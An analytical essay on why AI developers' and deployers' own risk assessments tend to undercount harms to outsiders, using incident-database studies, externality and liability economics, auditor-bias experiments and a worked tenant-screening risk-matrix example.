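# How organisations' own risk assessments count harms that fall on outsiders

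## Whose risk does a risk assessment measure, and who is harmed by AI?

A risk assessment is an organised attempt to work out what could go wrong with a project, how likely and how serious each problem would be, and what to do about it. Engineers, banks and hospitals have written them for decades. Organisations that build artificial intelligence (developers) or put it to use (deployers) now write them too, and they mostly assess themselves, using their own staff or paid consultants. This has an advantage, because few people know a system better than those who run it. But some of the harm from an AI system falls on people who never bought it, never used it and may never hear of it, and an organisation has less reason to consider their losses than its own. Whether self-assessments do give such harm less weight is an empirical question that remains partly open.

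Risk assessment methods differ more in vocabulary than in substance. Suppose a company is about to sell software that copies a person's voice from a short recording. Its assessors first set the scope by deciding which product, uses, countries and years to cover, and whose losses to consider. Next they list harms. The service might go down, a singer might sue over a copied voice, or a fraudster might clone a grandson's voice and phone his grandmother for money. The assessors score each harm for likelihood and severity, often on five-point scales, and multiply the two scores. Then they account for safeguards, such as a check that the speaker consented, and score the harms again to estimate the remaining, or residual, risk. Somebody with authority uses the scores to decide whether to launch, change or drop the product. Finally, the company reports the result to its board, a regulator or the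 public, or files it without reporting it.

Multiplying probability by severity can give very different results, even when the arithmetic is correct, depending on whose losses the assessor chooses to count. Suppose there is a 50% chance that scams with cloned voices will cost their victims £4 million next year, and that the company would then face £100,000 in legal bills. An assessor who counts everybody's losses puts the expected harm at 0.5 × £4.1 million, or £2.05 million. An assessor who counts only the company's losses puts it at 0.5 × £100,000, or £50,000.

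### Two traditions

Enterprise risk assessment, the tradition in which most boards and risk managers work, produces the smaller figure. It looks for whatever could stop an organisation from meeting its own objectives. Its best-known standard, ISO 31000, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2018), offers guidelines on "managing risk faced by organizations" and defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". Because objectives have to belong to somebody, risk under this definition exists from the point of view of a specific person or legal entity, as the Open Risk Manual, a wiki on risk management, explains. The defrauded grandmother is therefore a risk to the voice-cloning company only in so far as she affects one of its objectives, for example by suing it or talking to a newspaper.

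It would be unfair to conclude that ISO 31000 shuts outsiders out. The glossary entry European Union Agency for Railways' *Risk* reprints the definition with its notes, and under those notes objectives can have different aspects and apply at different levels. A company is free to adopt "do no harm to the public" as an objective, and any threat of harm to the public then becomes a risk in the ISO sense. But the company has to adopt it first. (The wording may change: ISO's *Risk management* (2018), to give the standard its title, is due for revision.)

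Unlike enterprise risk assessors, who look for threats to the organisation, people who write impact assessments want to know what a project could do to people, society or the environment, whether or not any of it ever affects the project's owner. In the classic case, the environmental assessment of a dam, assessors count the villagers whom the reservoir would displace and the fish that could no longer reach their spawning grounds. The dam company's profits have no bearing on how bad they judge those effects to be.

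The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) drew on both traditions in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023. NIST describes risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, and doesn't tie either to any one party's objectives. It then lists possible harms to people, organisations and ecosystems side by side. Harm to people includes harm to individuals' rights, safety and economic opportunity, discrimination against groups, and damage to such things as democratic participation. Harm to an organisation includes harm to its operations, finances and reputation. Harm to an ecosystem includes harm to the financial system, supply chains and the natural environment.

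NIST does not rank these headings or set how much risk is too much. It leaves "risk tolerance" to the organisation, and defines the term as readiness to bear risk in pursuit of objectives. The word "bear" fits poorly when the harm will fall on somebody else. An organisation could follow the framework faithfully, write something under every heading, and still weigh the entries as an enterprise assessor would.

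### Outsiders, and three ways to undercount them

An outsider is anyone who bears harm from a system without running it, buying it or choosing to use it. Some outsiders are identifiable third parties, such as a woman whose face appears in a fake pornographic video or a magazine swamped with machine-written stories. They can find out what happened, complain, and sometimes sue. Other harms fall on communities. Visual artists whose styles an image generator imitates are harmed as a group, but each artist's share of the harm may be small and hard to prove. Harm to society is spread more widely still. When fabricated recordings lead voters to doubt genuine ones, everyone is harmed slightly, without any particular person having a claim.

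Future users, the people who will one day depend on a system or its successors, are in the weakest position, as are future people generally. They cannot object to a decision made before they have heard of the product or before they are born.

The definition has borderline cases. A patient whose doctor relies on diagnostic software is an outsider because the patient did not choose the software, even though the hospital would call the patient a customer. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of responsibility after AI harms, similarly defines the public as people harmed during ordinary civic activities to which they have no alternative, such as walking down the street, crossing a border or taking part in an election. This group also includes schoolchildren, who cannot avoid going to school.

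Assessors can undercount such people by omission, which means never listing the harm: the voice-cloning company's list covers outages and lawsuits by singers and leaves out telephone fraud. They can also underscore it. The fraud is on the list, but at two out of five for severity, because the assessors pictured an angry letter and not an emptied savings account. Or the organisation can disregard a harm that its assessors scored properly, as when the fraud gets its five and the launch goes ahead with nobody giving it any weight. (A company that weighs the fraud seriously and launches because it judges the benefits to be larger has not disregarded anything, though it may still have judged badly.)

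Omitting a harm, scoring it too low and disregarding it require different evidence to detect. Anyone with a list of known harms can check an assessment for omissions. A critic needs an independent estimate of a harm's severity to show that it was scored too low. Disregard may leave no trace in the document, because it happens in the meeting afterwards. A better checklist helps prevent omissions but doesn't stop an organisation from disregarding a harm.

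### Who bears the harm in recorded incidents

How organisations count harm to outsiders would matter less if AI mostly hurt the people who build, buy and use it. The broadest evidence on who is harmed comes from public AI incident databases, which collect reports of AI systems contributing to harm.

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examines 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies). In each, the system at fault was generative, meaning that it produces new text, images, audio or video. Two of the researchers coded every case by hand. They trained together on a random tenth of the cases, coded the rest separately, and met periodically to settle disagreements. For each incident, they recorded up to two harmed parties, up to two harms, and any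 technical or human failures that contributed.

The coders sorted harmed parties by whether they dealt with the system directly and on purpose. Individual users, organisations that use the system, and its developer or deployer all count as "interacting". The non-interacting parties are individuals beyond the user, organisations beyond the user, communities, and society. This roughly matches the distinction between insiders and outsiders, but a job applicant who has to talk to a recruiting chatbot would probably count as interacting, despite having little say in whether to use it.

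One incident can harm both a user and someone else. In *Existing Risks of Generative AI*, a talk on the same data, Li and Bickersteth (2025) describe a Colorado lawyer who filed a motion citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The court denied the motion. The coders recorded both the lawyer and the lawyer's client as harmed, the lawyer as the user and the client as an individual beyond the user.

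Across the 499 incidents, most of the harm fell on parties who were not interacting with the system. Li and colleagues show the split by party in a bar chart without figures, but much of it can be worked out from their counts by type of harm. The most common type was harm to autonomy, which they coded 178 times and which consists almost entirely of impersonation and the loss of rights over one's work or likeness. In all but one case it fell on individuals or organisations beyond the user. Political and economic harm came next, with 106 entries, all but one of which fell on society. Only reputational harm tended to fall on those interacting with the system. Enterprise assessors already watch reputation closely, so even an inward-looking assessment is likely to catch this type of harm.

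| Category of harm (Li and colleagues) | Times coded | Commonest harm within it |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 178 | Impersonation or identity theft (108) |
| Political and economic | 106 | Political manipulation or interference (95) |
| Misinformation | 84 | Spreading misconceptions or false beliefs (68) |
| Societal and cultural | 80 | Flooding spaces meant for human work, such as magazine submissions (26) |
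| Reputational | 80 | Loss of confidence or trust (58) |
| Representation and toxicity | 71 | Toxic content (48) |
| Psychological | 69 | Sexualisation (46) |
| Financial and business | 62 | Loss of money or earnings (52) |
| Privacy and security | 47 | Exclusion, and cyberattacks (11 each) |
| Human rights and civil liberties | 14 | Erosion of due process (13) |
| Physical | 9 | Loss of life (5) |
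| Environmental | 2 | Pollution, and excessive energy use (1 each) |

The counts add up to 802, more than the number of incidents, because one incident could carry two harms.

The causes of harm also differed between the two groups. Li and colleagues coded malicious use 198 times, more than any other failure, and most of those cases involved deepfakes (fabricated images, video or audio of real people). In malicious use, the software may be working exactly as its maker intended, but the user is using it to hurt someone else. Harm to users and developers themselves most often came from hallucination, where the system states something false as though it were fact. A company that tests whether its model gives accurate answers is therefore mainly protecting its users. To find the harm to everyone else, its assessors have to look at what people do with the product, and Li and colleagues suspect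 that even this will not be enough.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer and much larger collection of 9,001 incidents from 2016 to September 2026, involving AI of every kind, and then matches incidents to companies' securities filings. Malicious actors and misuse again account for a large share of the incidents, at 43%.

One coding rule in the 499-incident study tilts the result slightly towards outsiders. When an incident involved more than two harms, the coders kept the two most severe, and they judged severity partly by the scale of the harmed party. This favours "society" over a single user. But the rule affects only those incidents, and Li and colleagues describe the majority who had not interacted with the AI as overwhelming, so the rule is unlikely to have created that majority.

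An earlier study, *Decoding Real-World Artificial Intelligence Incidents* (Velázquez and colleagues, 2024), used large language models to sort 639 incident reports by what harm occurred, where it originated and who suffered it. According to Li and colleagues, this study found, by contrast, that the vast majority of incidents harmed the person directly interacting with the system, and that most of the harm was not malicious.

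Li and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the technology. The 639 incidents cover a wide range of AI systems, whereas theirs all involve generative AI. This is plausible, because when a driver-assistance system fails, the driver is the first person in danger. A generated video can spread and hurt the people it depicts or fools, who are usually far from the person who typed the prompt. Li and colleagues also cite Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang (2024), who found that most harms from speech generators did not affect the person using the generator.

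This explanation is probably right as far as it goes, but it does not seem to go all the way. The figures in *From Incidents to Insights* come from the AI Incident Database, which covers AI of all kinds. The public suffered harm in 39% of incidents, users in 35% and vulnerable people in 34%, with many incidents touching more than one group. If non-generative AI overwhelmingly hurt the person interacting with it, one would expect users to be well ahead in such a database, and they are slightly behind. (Some of those incidents are themselves generative, which muddies the comparison.)

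Different definitions may explain part of the gap. A person misidentified by a facial-recognition camera has directly encountered the system, so one study could class them as interacting with it. Li and colleagues would class the same person as a third party, because their test requires intention.

Language models that classify incident reports also introduce errors. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports that they occasionally invent details and tend to bunch their scores in a narrow part of the scale. This objection has weakened as models have improved. Allmendinger and colleagues had two recent models label the same incidents independently. The models' labels for who suffered the harm had a Cohen's kappa of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, though models from 2024 may have done worse.

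For generative AI, then, the hand-coded result deserves more trust, and most of the recorded harm falls on outsiders. For AI as a whole, recorded harm looks much more evenly divided between users and outsiders, and the split depends on how "user" is defined.

### What never becomes an incident

All of these figures count reports, which are a skewed sample of harm. The AI Incident Database relies on voluntary submissions from the public and from experts, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative cautions that the reports vary in quality and depth. The OECD monitor described in *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* instead picks incidents out of the international news, using a service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day. Either way, somebody has to notice the harm and think it worth writing about. Allmendinger and colleagues expect this to inflate the share of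 large companies in the English-speaking world and to hide harm to less visible communities.

*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), an analysis of 202 privacy and ethical incidents, found that developers and users of AI report too little. Because of problems like this, *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, treats its counts as frequencies within the collected reports, not as rates among children who use AI.

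The largest gap is in harms that build up slowly. Both of the databases that Li and colleagues used define an incident as a single event, and the AIAAIC's definition adds that it should be sudden. A harm that builds up over years has no single date and doesn't make headlines. The 802 harms that Li and colleagues coded include two environmental entries and one case of job loss, but this doesn't mean that only one person has lost a job because of generative AI. *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) examined how well the categories in two popular incident trackers reveal risks to workers. Li and colleagues also chose not to speculate about where an incident might lead. They recorded a system that trains on copyrighted pictures as a present loss of rights and left out any later fall in the value of artists' work.

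Better records could raise or lower the outsiders' share of recorded harm. They could raise it because a good deal of slow harm, such as damage to the climate, public trust and livelihoods, falls on communities and society. But Li and colleagues note that some cumulative harms, including addiction, isolation and the decay of critical thinking, may fall largely on users and could change the balance over time. They also suspect that the press over-reports deepfakes, whose victims are mostly third parties, because they are sensational and easy to grasp. Losses inside organisations, meanwhile, are easy to hide. A retailer whose forecasting model orders too many coats has no reason to tell the press, and developers have little incentive to publish the problems they find in testing.

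Incident counts also treat all incidents equally, so a forged recording that reaches an entire electorate has the same weight as a lawyer's botched motion.

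## Why would an organisation that grades itself undercount outsiders?

In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone who had no part in the decision that caused it. Factory smoke is the textbook example, and most of the recorded harm from generative AI also fits the definition. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) point out in *AI Governance through Markets* that a firm that values an AI investment by its expected financial return leaves out externalities unless someone explicitly includes them. How much this matters depends on how much of the harm's cost the firm eventually bears.

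Let *p* be the probability of an incident in a given year, *F* the organisation's own loss if it happens, and *E* the loss to outsiders. Some share of *E*, call it *s*, returns to the organisation as fines, damages, lost sales or other costs. An organisation that looks only at its own money then counts an expected loss of

*p*(*F* + *sE*),

while society as a whole, the organisation included, bears

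*p*(*F* + *E*).

Compensation moves part of the loss from the victims to the organisation, so it doesn't change the second figure. Even a completely selfish organisation weighs a stranger's loss like its own if *s* is 100%, but it ignores that loss if *s* is zero.

A hypothetical company sells tenant-screening software to landlords. The tenants, who have no say in it, are outsiders. A serious fault would cost the company $5 million in repairs and lost contracts. It would also cost wrongly rejected tenants a total of $45 million, a tenth of which the company would end up paying. The company could cut the chance of such a fault from 2% to 1% a year by running an extra check that costs $300,000 a year.

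The check is worth 1% of $50 million, or $500,000, to society, but only 1% of $9.5 million, or $95,000, to the company. The company therefore declines, and society is $200,000 a year worse off than if the company had bought the check. Modest improvements in the law wouldn't change the decision. Doubling *s* to 20% raises the check's value to the company to only $140,000, and *s* would have to exceed about 56% for the company to buy it.

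Companies will, however, sometimes pay more than the expected loss to avoid a bad surprise. Tomei and colleagues model this by subtracting λσ from the expected return, where σ is the standard deviation of returns and λ measures the firm's aversion to risk. If the screening company had no other source of uncertainty, the check would lower σ by about $385,000, and any λ above roughly 0.53 would make it worth buying. A small, risk-averse company might therefore protect the tenants out of self-interest. But if unrelated factors already give the company's profits a standard deviation of $50 million, the check lowers σ by less than $10,000, and risk aversion adds little reason to buy it. Tomei and colleagues add that λ is low during AI hype cycles.

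### What keeps the returning share low

The company could easily end up paying 10% of the tenants' losses. It would pay that share if half of the losses fell on tenants who eventually learned that software was to blame, 40% of those losses led to a successful claim, and successful claimants recovered half of what they lost (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1).

Each of those fractions could be lower. A loss of $45 million spread over 30,000 tenants is $1,500 each, which is probably less than a lawyer would charge to find out whether there was a case. A tenant who does sue has to prove that the software caused the rejection, without having seen the score or knowing whether the landlord would have said no anyway. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists four considerations that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better. Two of them are the chance that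 an injurer will never face a suit and the possibility that the injurer can't pay.

Shavell's later article *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) works out that second possibility. A person with $30,000 who might incur a liability of $100,000 will treat it as a liability of $30,000, because nobody can collect the rest. In Shavell's model an injurer chooses a level of care *x*, which costs *x* and lowers the probability of an accident, *p*(*x*). If an accident would cause a loss *L*, the best level of care for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*. A risk-neutral injurer who is liable for any accident but has assets *y* smaller than *L* will minimise *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* instead. Poorer injurers therefore take less care, and below some level of assets they take none. Injurers who could not pay for the full loss may also take up activities that they should have avoided. Shavell's example is an electric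 utility with $100 million of assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing losses in the billions.

Suppose the screening company has total assets of $20 million and the courts charge it for every dollar of harm. An incident would then cost it $20 million, because it has no more to lose. The check is worth $200,000 to the company, which still declines the check.

The outcome changes if the courts apply a negligence rule, under which an injurer pays only if it took too little care. If the courts regard the check as part of proper care, a company that buys it pays $300,000 and keeps a 1% chance of losing its own $5 million, for a total expected cost of $350,000. A company that skips it has a 2% chance of losing all $20 million, an expected cost of $400,000. The company therefore buys the check. Shavell proves more generally that the judgment-proof problem is milder under negligence.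 But a court has to know which precautions count as proper care, and it may have little basis for deciding that for a new kind of AI system.

Insurance is only a partial remedy, because people who could cause more harm than they can pay for have good reason to buy less than full cover, or none. If Shavell's person with $30,000 insured against the full $100,000 loss, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that other people would otherwise bear.

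Corporate law can limit liability further, because a parent company doesn't usually have to pay its subsidiary's debts. Akey and Appel (2020) tested whether this protection changes behaviour in *The Limits of Limited Liability*. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the US Supreme Court narrowed the circumstances in which a parent must pay to clean up an insolvent subsidiary's toxic site. Courts in some parts of the country already applied a narrow rule, so plants there served as a comparison group. Where the ruling gave parents new protection, plants put about 5–9% more toxic pollution into the ground over the next five years than the comparison plants did. Output and employment did not measurably change, but production changes meant to reduce pollution fell by 15–17%. The effects were strongest in the less solvent subsidiaries, as Shavell's model would suggest.

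This is good evidence that care responds to *s*, because the plants did not choose the ruling. But the evidence comes from factories, and nobody seems to have run a comparable test on AI companies.

Delay also shrinks the returning share. If the screening company had to pay its $4.5 million twenty years after the incident, and discounted future money at 10% a year, the payment would count as about $670,000 in today's decision, equivalent to an *s* of 1.5%. Victims who do not yet exist have even less influence on the company, because they can't sue, complain or take their custom elsewhere, and by the time they can, it may have dissolved.

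Several of these weaknesses came together at DuPont, which emitted the toxic chemical PFOA for six decades. Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, use the case to study how litigation, regulation and reputation can all fail at once. The damage cost DuPont around a billion dollars. Even so, according to a 2017 summary of the paper on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, managers who foresaw every later legal liability would still have preferred to pollute if they put the chance of detection below 19%. An earlier abstract of the paper identifies the long lag between emitting the chemical and paying for it as the key. DuPont was studied because the harm was so large and the company's papers came out in court, so this extreme case is a poor guide to how often companies have such an incentive to pollute.

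### Too little care, or a false report?

The model directly implies that the screening company will disregard the harm, but not that it will omit the harm or score it too low. Its assessors could report the harm accurately, writing "$45 million" in the risk register and scoring it five out of five, and management could still decline the check. Even a wholly selfish company needs a fair estimate of *E* to work out what *sE* will cost it, so an assessment that misleads its managers is of no use to them.

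A company has a reason to misreport once someone else acts on its assessment. Suppose a regulator licenses only systems whose expected harm to outsiders is below $600,000 a year. The accurate figure for the screening software is 2% of $45 million, or $900,000. The company can buy the check, which lowers the expected harm to $450,000. Or it can skip the check, write "1%" instead of "2%", and report the same $450,000. Misreporting saves the company $300,000 a year, less what it expects to lose if it is caught. A regulator that attaches consequences to an assessment therefore gives the company a reason to understate the harm, and needs some way to verify what the company reports.

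Courts create a similar temptation. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* could rule out ignorance as an explanation of DuPont's conduct because it had internal papers disclosed in trials. Few documents could help a claimant more than one showing that the company foresaw the harm, priced the safeguard and turned it down. If an honest entry in the screening company's register would make the tenants' case easier to prove, and so raise *s* from 10% to 20%, writing it adds 2% of $4.5 million, or $90,000 a year, to the company's expected costs. A company lawyer who sees this may suggest discussing the matter by phone, or replacing "will wrongly reject tenants" with "potential accuracy considerations".

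Not looking for an obvious danger also carries legal risk, because a company's failure to look may itself be negligent. Which risk seems greater will depend on the law and on who is advising the company. The DuPont papers show that such documents can become public, but not that companies write fewer of them as a result. Direct evidence on whether they do is scarce.

### Bias without bad faith

An assessor can score a harm too low without being cynical or even thinking about lawsuits. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors five hypothetical accounting problems that the rules did not clearly settle. They told half of the auditors that the company had hired them, and the other half that they worked for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time, and the second group 21%.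 The auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction, but not by a statistically significant amount.

The participants had reason to be on guard against bias. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice, and they had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias".

A second experiment tested whether people believe their own slanted judgements. Moore and colleagues put 112 volunteers into groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each side, and had them negotiate the sale of a company. Each agent also gave the experimenters a private estimate of the company's value. Eight professors of accounting and finance had put the value at $14 million, and any agent who came within $3 million of that earned a bonus. Even so, the sellers' agents averaged $17.6 million and the buyers'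 agents $9.8 million. The agents knew their role had affected them but had little idea how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, when those estimates averaged more than $4 million below the experts' figure.

Agents paid a flat fee, who had nothing to gain from the sale, were also biased, and the form of payment made no significant difference to the private estimates. However, with only 56 agents across six conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of payment. If this result carries over to risk assessment, a bonus for honesty will do little to correct an assessor who already believes the low score. Field studies of auditors paid by the firms they inspect raise the same worry.

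Outside the laboratory, such pressure can build up over years. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call this process "moral seduction" and use it to explain why professionals often don't realise how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. Bazerman and colleagues add in *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* that people worry less about harming a statistical victim than a known one, which is especially relevant to outsiders. An employee who scores the harm from tenant-screening software may personally know the product manager whose launch depends on the score, but has probably never met a rejected tenant.

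Extending this bias from valuing companies to scoring harms is an inference, but it seems reasonable because a five-point severity scale leaves at least as much room for judgement as an accounting standard does. The bias depends on the assessor's role, however, and a safety team whose budget depends on the number of dangers it finds might tend to overstate them.

### Replies to the argument

The best-known defence of companies that pursue their own value is that harm to outsiders eventually hurts the company too. Michael Jensen, a financial economist, argued that a company cannot maximise its long-run value while mistreating any group that matters to it. Staff leave, neighbours fight the next permit, and legislators pass laws. On this view, *s* is far higher than a count of lawsuits would suggest, and a company that ignores outsiders misjudges its own interests.

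This works well for employees, customers and suppliers, who can take something away from the company. A rejected tenant never gave the screening company any money, so they have no payments to withhold. Jensen himself treated externalities as an exception and left them to government.

Share prices can be used to test the argument. If investors expected a polluter to lose sales and goodwill on top of its fines, its market value should fall by more than the fines. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that it fell by about the same amount as the legal penalties. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, confirmed the result and also found no significant reputational penalty on average in more recent data. These studies cover violations of environmental law that became public, and an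 AI company that sells to consumers may have more of a reputation to lose than a chemical plant. Still, they suggest that concern for reputation gives companies little extra reason to avoid harm where the law is weak, as it is for the many harms from AI that break no law.

Owners can also care about outsiders even when it earns them nothing. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) argue that a company should serve its shareholders' welfare, not just the share price, when shareholders have such concerns and the company can't neatly separate its externalities from its production. One way they propose to do this is to let shareholders vote on company policy. The owners' concern would have to be fairly strong to change the screening company's decision. With *s* at 10%, they would buy the check only if they were willing to give up about 51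 cents to spare the tenants a dollar of uncompensated loss.

For the largest dangers, some people reply that developers are in the same boat as everyone else. If an AI system could kill most of humanity, its makers would die too, and no fine could concentrate their minds better. This does rule out the crude picture of a company with nothing at stake. But *F* has a ceiling, because developers can lose only their own lives and fortunes, while *E* grows with the number of people in danger. The developers also collect an unusually large part of the gains. Someone who stands to become very rich might accept a 1-in-1,000 chance of death, as mountaineers do for less, and that is no reason for eight billion other people to accept it. Competition weakens the restraint further, since a developer who expects a rival to run the same risk anyway gains little safety by holding back. (What developers' own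 safety frameworks do about such risks is a separate question.)

Outsiders also receive benefits that the organisation doesn't count, and the externality argument leaves these out. A good translation model, for example, helps people who read its translations without paying for them. When a selfish company decides whether to launch, it ignores both these benefits and the part of the harm that doesn't come back to it, so it may launch when it shouldn't or hold back when it should launch. Without the extra check, the screening company ignores expected harm of 2% of $40.5 million, or $810,000 a year. If its software brought outsiders more than $810,000 a year in benefits that the company also ignored, say by making landlords willing to let flats that now stand empty, the company would be too reluctant to launch.

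The same reply is much weaker when applied to the decision about the safeguard. If the software brings the same benefits with or without the safeguard, those benefits cancel out, and the safeguard is still worth $500,000 to society and $95,000 to the company. Benefits affect that decision only where the safeguard would reduce them, for instance by delaying a useful product or making it refuse harmless requests.

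A final objection is that companies lack the knowledge to count these harms, not the motive. Nobody can say with confidence what a general-purpose AI system will do to the labour market or to public trust over ten years, so a company that leaves such effects out of its assessment may not know what to write. If so, research would help more than taxing the harm or widening liability. DuPont's papers rule out this explanation in its case, but it is probably at least partly true of many AI companies.

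However, what an organisation knows about a harm depends partly on what it pays to find out, and the returning share affects that too. Suppose the screening company can't tell whether a fault would cost tenants $10 million or $80 million, and thinks the two equally likely. The average is still $45 million. If the harm is $10 million, the check is worth $150,000 a year to society, which is less than it costs. If the harm is $80 million, the check is worth $850,000 a year and should be bought. A study that settled the question would be worth up to $75,000 a year to society, because half of the time it would prevent a wasted purchase. But the check is worth only $60,000 a year to the company in the first case and $130,000 in the second, so the company would decline it either way. It therefore has no reason to pay for the study, and its assessors can go on truthfully reporting that the size of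 the harm is unknown.

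## At which steps of an assessment do outside harms drop out?

Suppose the tenant-screening company does examine its risks, and its software is working as designed. The software produces 100,000 reports a year, each recommending that a landlord accept or reject an applicant. It wrongly flags 1% of applicants, so 1,000 people who would have been good tenants may lose a flat. It also misses a bad risk in 0.2% of reports, which leaves 200 landlords with tenants who stop paying. An honest assessor could follow an ordinary procedure and still conclude that the landlords' problem is bigger.

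### What the severity scale measures

The assessors score likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and enter the scores in a grid called a risk matrix. They base likelihood on cases per year: 5 for 1,000 or more, 4 for 100 to 999, 3 for 10 to 99, 2 for one to nine, and 1 for anything rarer. Severity measures loss to the company. Wrongly flagging an applicant gets a 1 for severity because rejected applicants seldom cost the company anything, while missing a bad risk gets a 3 because an angry landlord may cancel the contract.

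| Error | Cases a year | Likelihood | Severity to the company | Score | Severity to the person harmed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful flag | 1,000 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| Missed bad risk | 200 | 4 | 3 | 12 | 3 | 12 |

Under the company's rules, a score below 10 needs no action, the product team deals with scores of 10 to 14, and a senior executive has to approve anything from 15 up. When harms are scored by loss to the company, wrongful flags need no action but missed risks need a fix. The easiest fix is to flag more people. If a stricter cut-off reduces missed risks from 200 to 90 and doubles wrongful flags to 2,000, the score for missed risks falls from 12 to 9. The score for wrongful flags stays at 5, because likelihood was already at the top of its scale. The product now looks safer on paper, even though another 1,000 people a year lose flats.

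The last two columns use a different severity scale, on which 4 means lasting damage to someone's home, health or livelihood and 3 means a serious loss from which the victim can recover. Wrongful flags now score 20 and the order reverses, although the software and its error rates are the same.

Assessors could reasonably disagree about that rating of 4. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that curators of the AI Incident Database often give the same incident different severity ratings. With a 3, wrongful flags would score 15 and still come first, but with a 2 they would score 10 and fall behind again.

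The company's scale would call for no action even if its assessors remembered that applicants can sue. In 2022 two rejected applicants, Mary Louis and Monica Douglas, sued SafeRent Solutions, a real company that sells screening scores to American landlords. SafeRent agreed to pay up to $2.275 million under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024). If the invented company foresaw such a lawsuit and gave it the maximum severity of 5, the likelihood would still be 1, because such lawsuits happen less than once a year. The lawsuit would score 5 (1 × 5), the same as the wrongful flags (5 × 1), and would also need no action.

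### Whom the list leaves out

The scale only matters for harms that somebody has listed. Assessors who ask what could go wrong for users will list only harms to landlords. If they ask about applicants, they will include the 1,000 who are wrongly flagged, but not the people who would have moved in with them. If each applicant had 1.5 housemates or relatives on average, 2,500 people, including the applicants, would lose a home to wrongful flags each year.

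Some people are harmed without the software producing a report on them. Both SafeRent plaintiffs held housing vouchers, public subsidies that pay part of a low-income tenant's rent directly to the landlord. The Community Action Agency of Somerville, a local nonprofit that helps voucher holders find flats, joined their lawsuit. Kelley (2023), in *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, summarises the agency's claim that it could not afford to keep encouraging clients to apply to landlords who used SafeRent, because so many applications would be futile. A client who never applies can't be counted as wrongly flagged. The agency also said it had spent its own time and money on the obstacles that screening companies create.

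Even the likelihood scores depend on who is in a position to complain. A landlord knows when a tenant has stopped paying and can tell the company, but nobody finds out whether a rejected applicant would have paid. The company could therefore estimate the 0.2% fairly closely from its records, but not the 1%. To estimate the 1%, it would have to persuade some landlords to accept applicants whom the software rejects, or trace rejected applicants to their next tenancy. An assessor who relied on the complaints file might score wrongful flags as rare.

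The period an assessment covers also affects how much outside harm it counts. Suppose a bad tenant costs a landlord $6,000, all within a year, while a wrongly rejected applicant pays $150 a month more for another flat. Over one year, the landlords lose $1.2 million and the applicants $1.8 million. Over a three-year tenancy, the landlords' loss is still $1.2 million, but the applicants' loss grows to $5.4 million. The harm to applicants isn't only financial. Louis says she had to move somewhere more expensive, with fewer amenities, in a high-crime area.

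### Averages, neighbouring products and untested safeguards

A 1% error rate can be an average of very different rates for different groups. Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 applicants hold vouchers, and the software wrongly flags 5% of them, or 500 people. The other 500 wrongful flags are spread across the remaining 90,000 applicants, a rate of about 0.56%. The software is then nine times as likely to wrongly flag a voucher holder as another applicant.

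The plaintiffs' *Amended Complaint* (2022) describes how a gap like this could arise. It alleges that SafeRent's score drew on credit history, including debts unrelated to renting, and ignored vouchers, although a Massachusetts voucher covers on average more than 73% of the rent. The complaint adds that median credit scores in October 2021 were 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for white consumers. These figures describe the score's inputs and don't establish how often the score was wrong about each group. The case ended before any court decided that question.

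Splitting the average by group can lower the scores on a matrix that counts cases. If voucher holders and everyone else have separate rows, each row has 500 wrongful flags, so each gets a 4 for likelihood and scores 16 instead of the combined row's 20. With eleven groups of about 90 cases each, every row scores 12 and none reaches the senior executive. Assessors who want to see the gap between groups should compare their rates and also keep the combined row.

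How much harm a wrongful flag does also depends on which screening systems other landlords use. Someone who applies for five flats, each screened by a different system with an independent 1% chance of error, has a 1-in-10-billion chance of five wrongful rejections. If all five landlords buy the same score and set the same cut-off, the chance is 1 in 100. Real screening systems fall in between, because companies that buy the same credit files tend to make the same mistakes. An assessment of a single product misses this. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, argue more generally that risk assessments often centre on the technology and overlook risks that arise from its interaction with society. They give this as their reason for studying news coverage, but their study does not measure it.

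Next, the assessors give credit for safeguards. The screening company plans an appeals page, and the assessors assume it will correct 95% of wrongful flags before the flat goes to someone else. That would leave 50 cases a year and a residual score of 3 × 4 = 12, which the product team can handle by itself. If the page corrected only 10%, 900 cases would remain, the score would be 16, and the decision would go to the senior executive. Nobody has tested the page, so who makes the decision depends on a guess about how well it will work.

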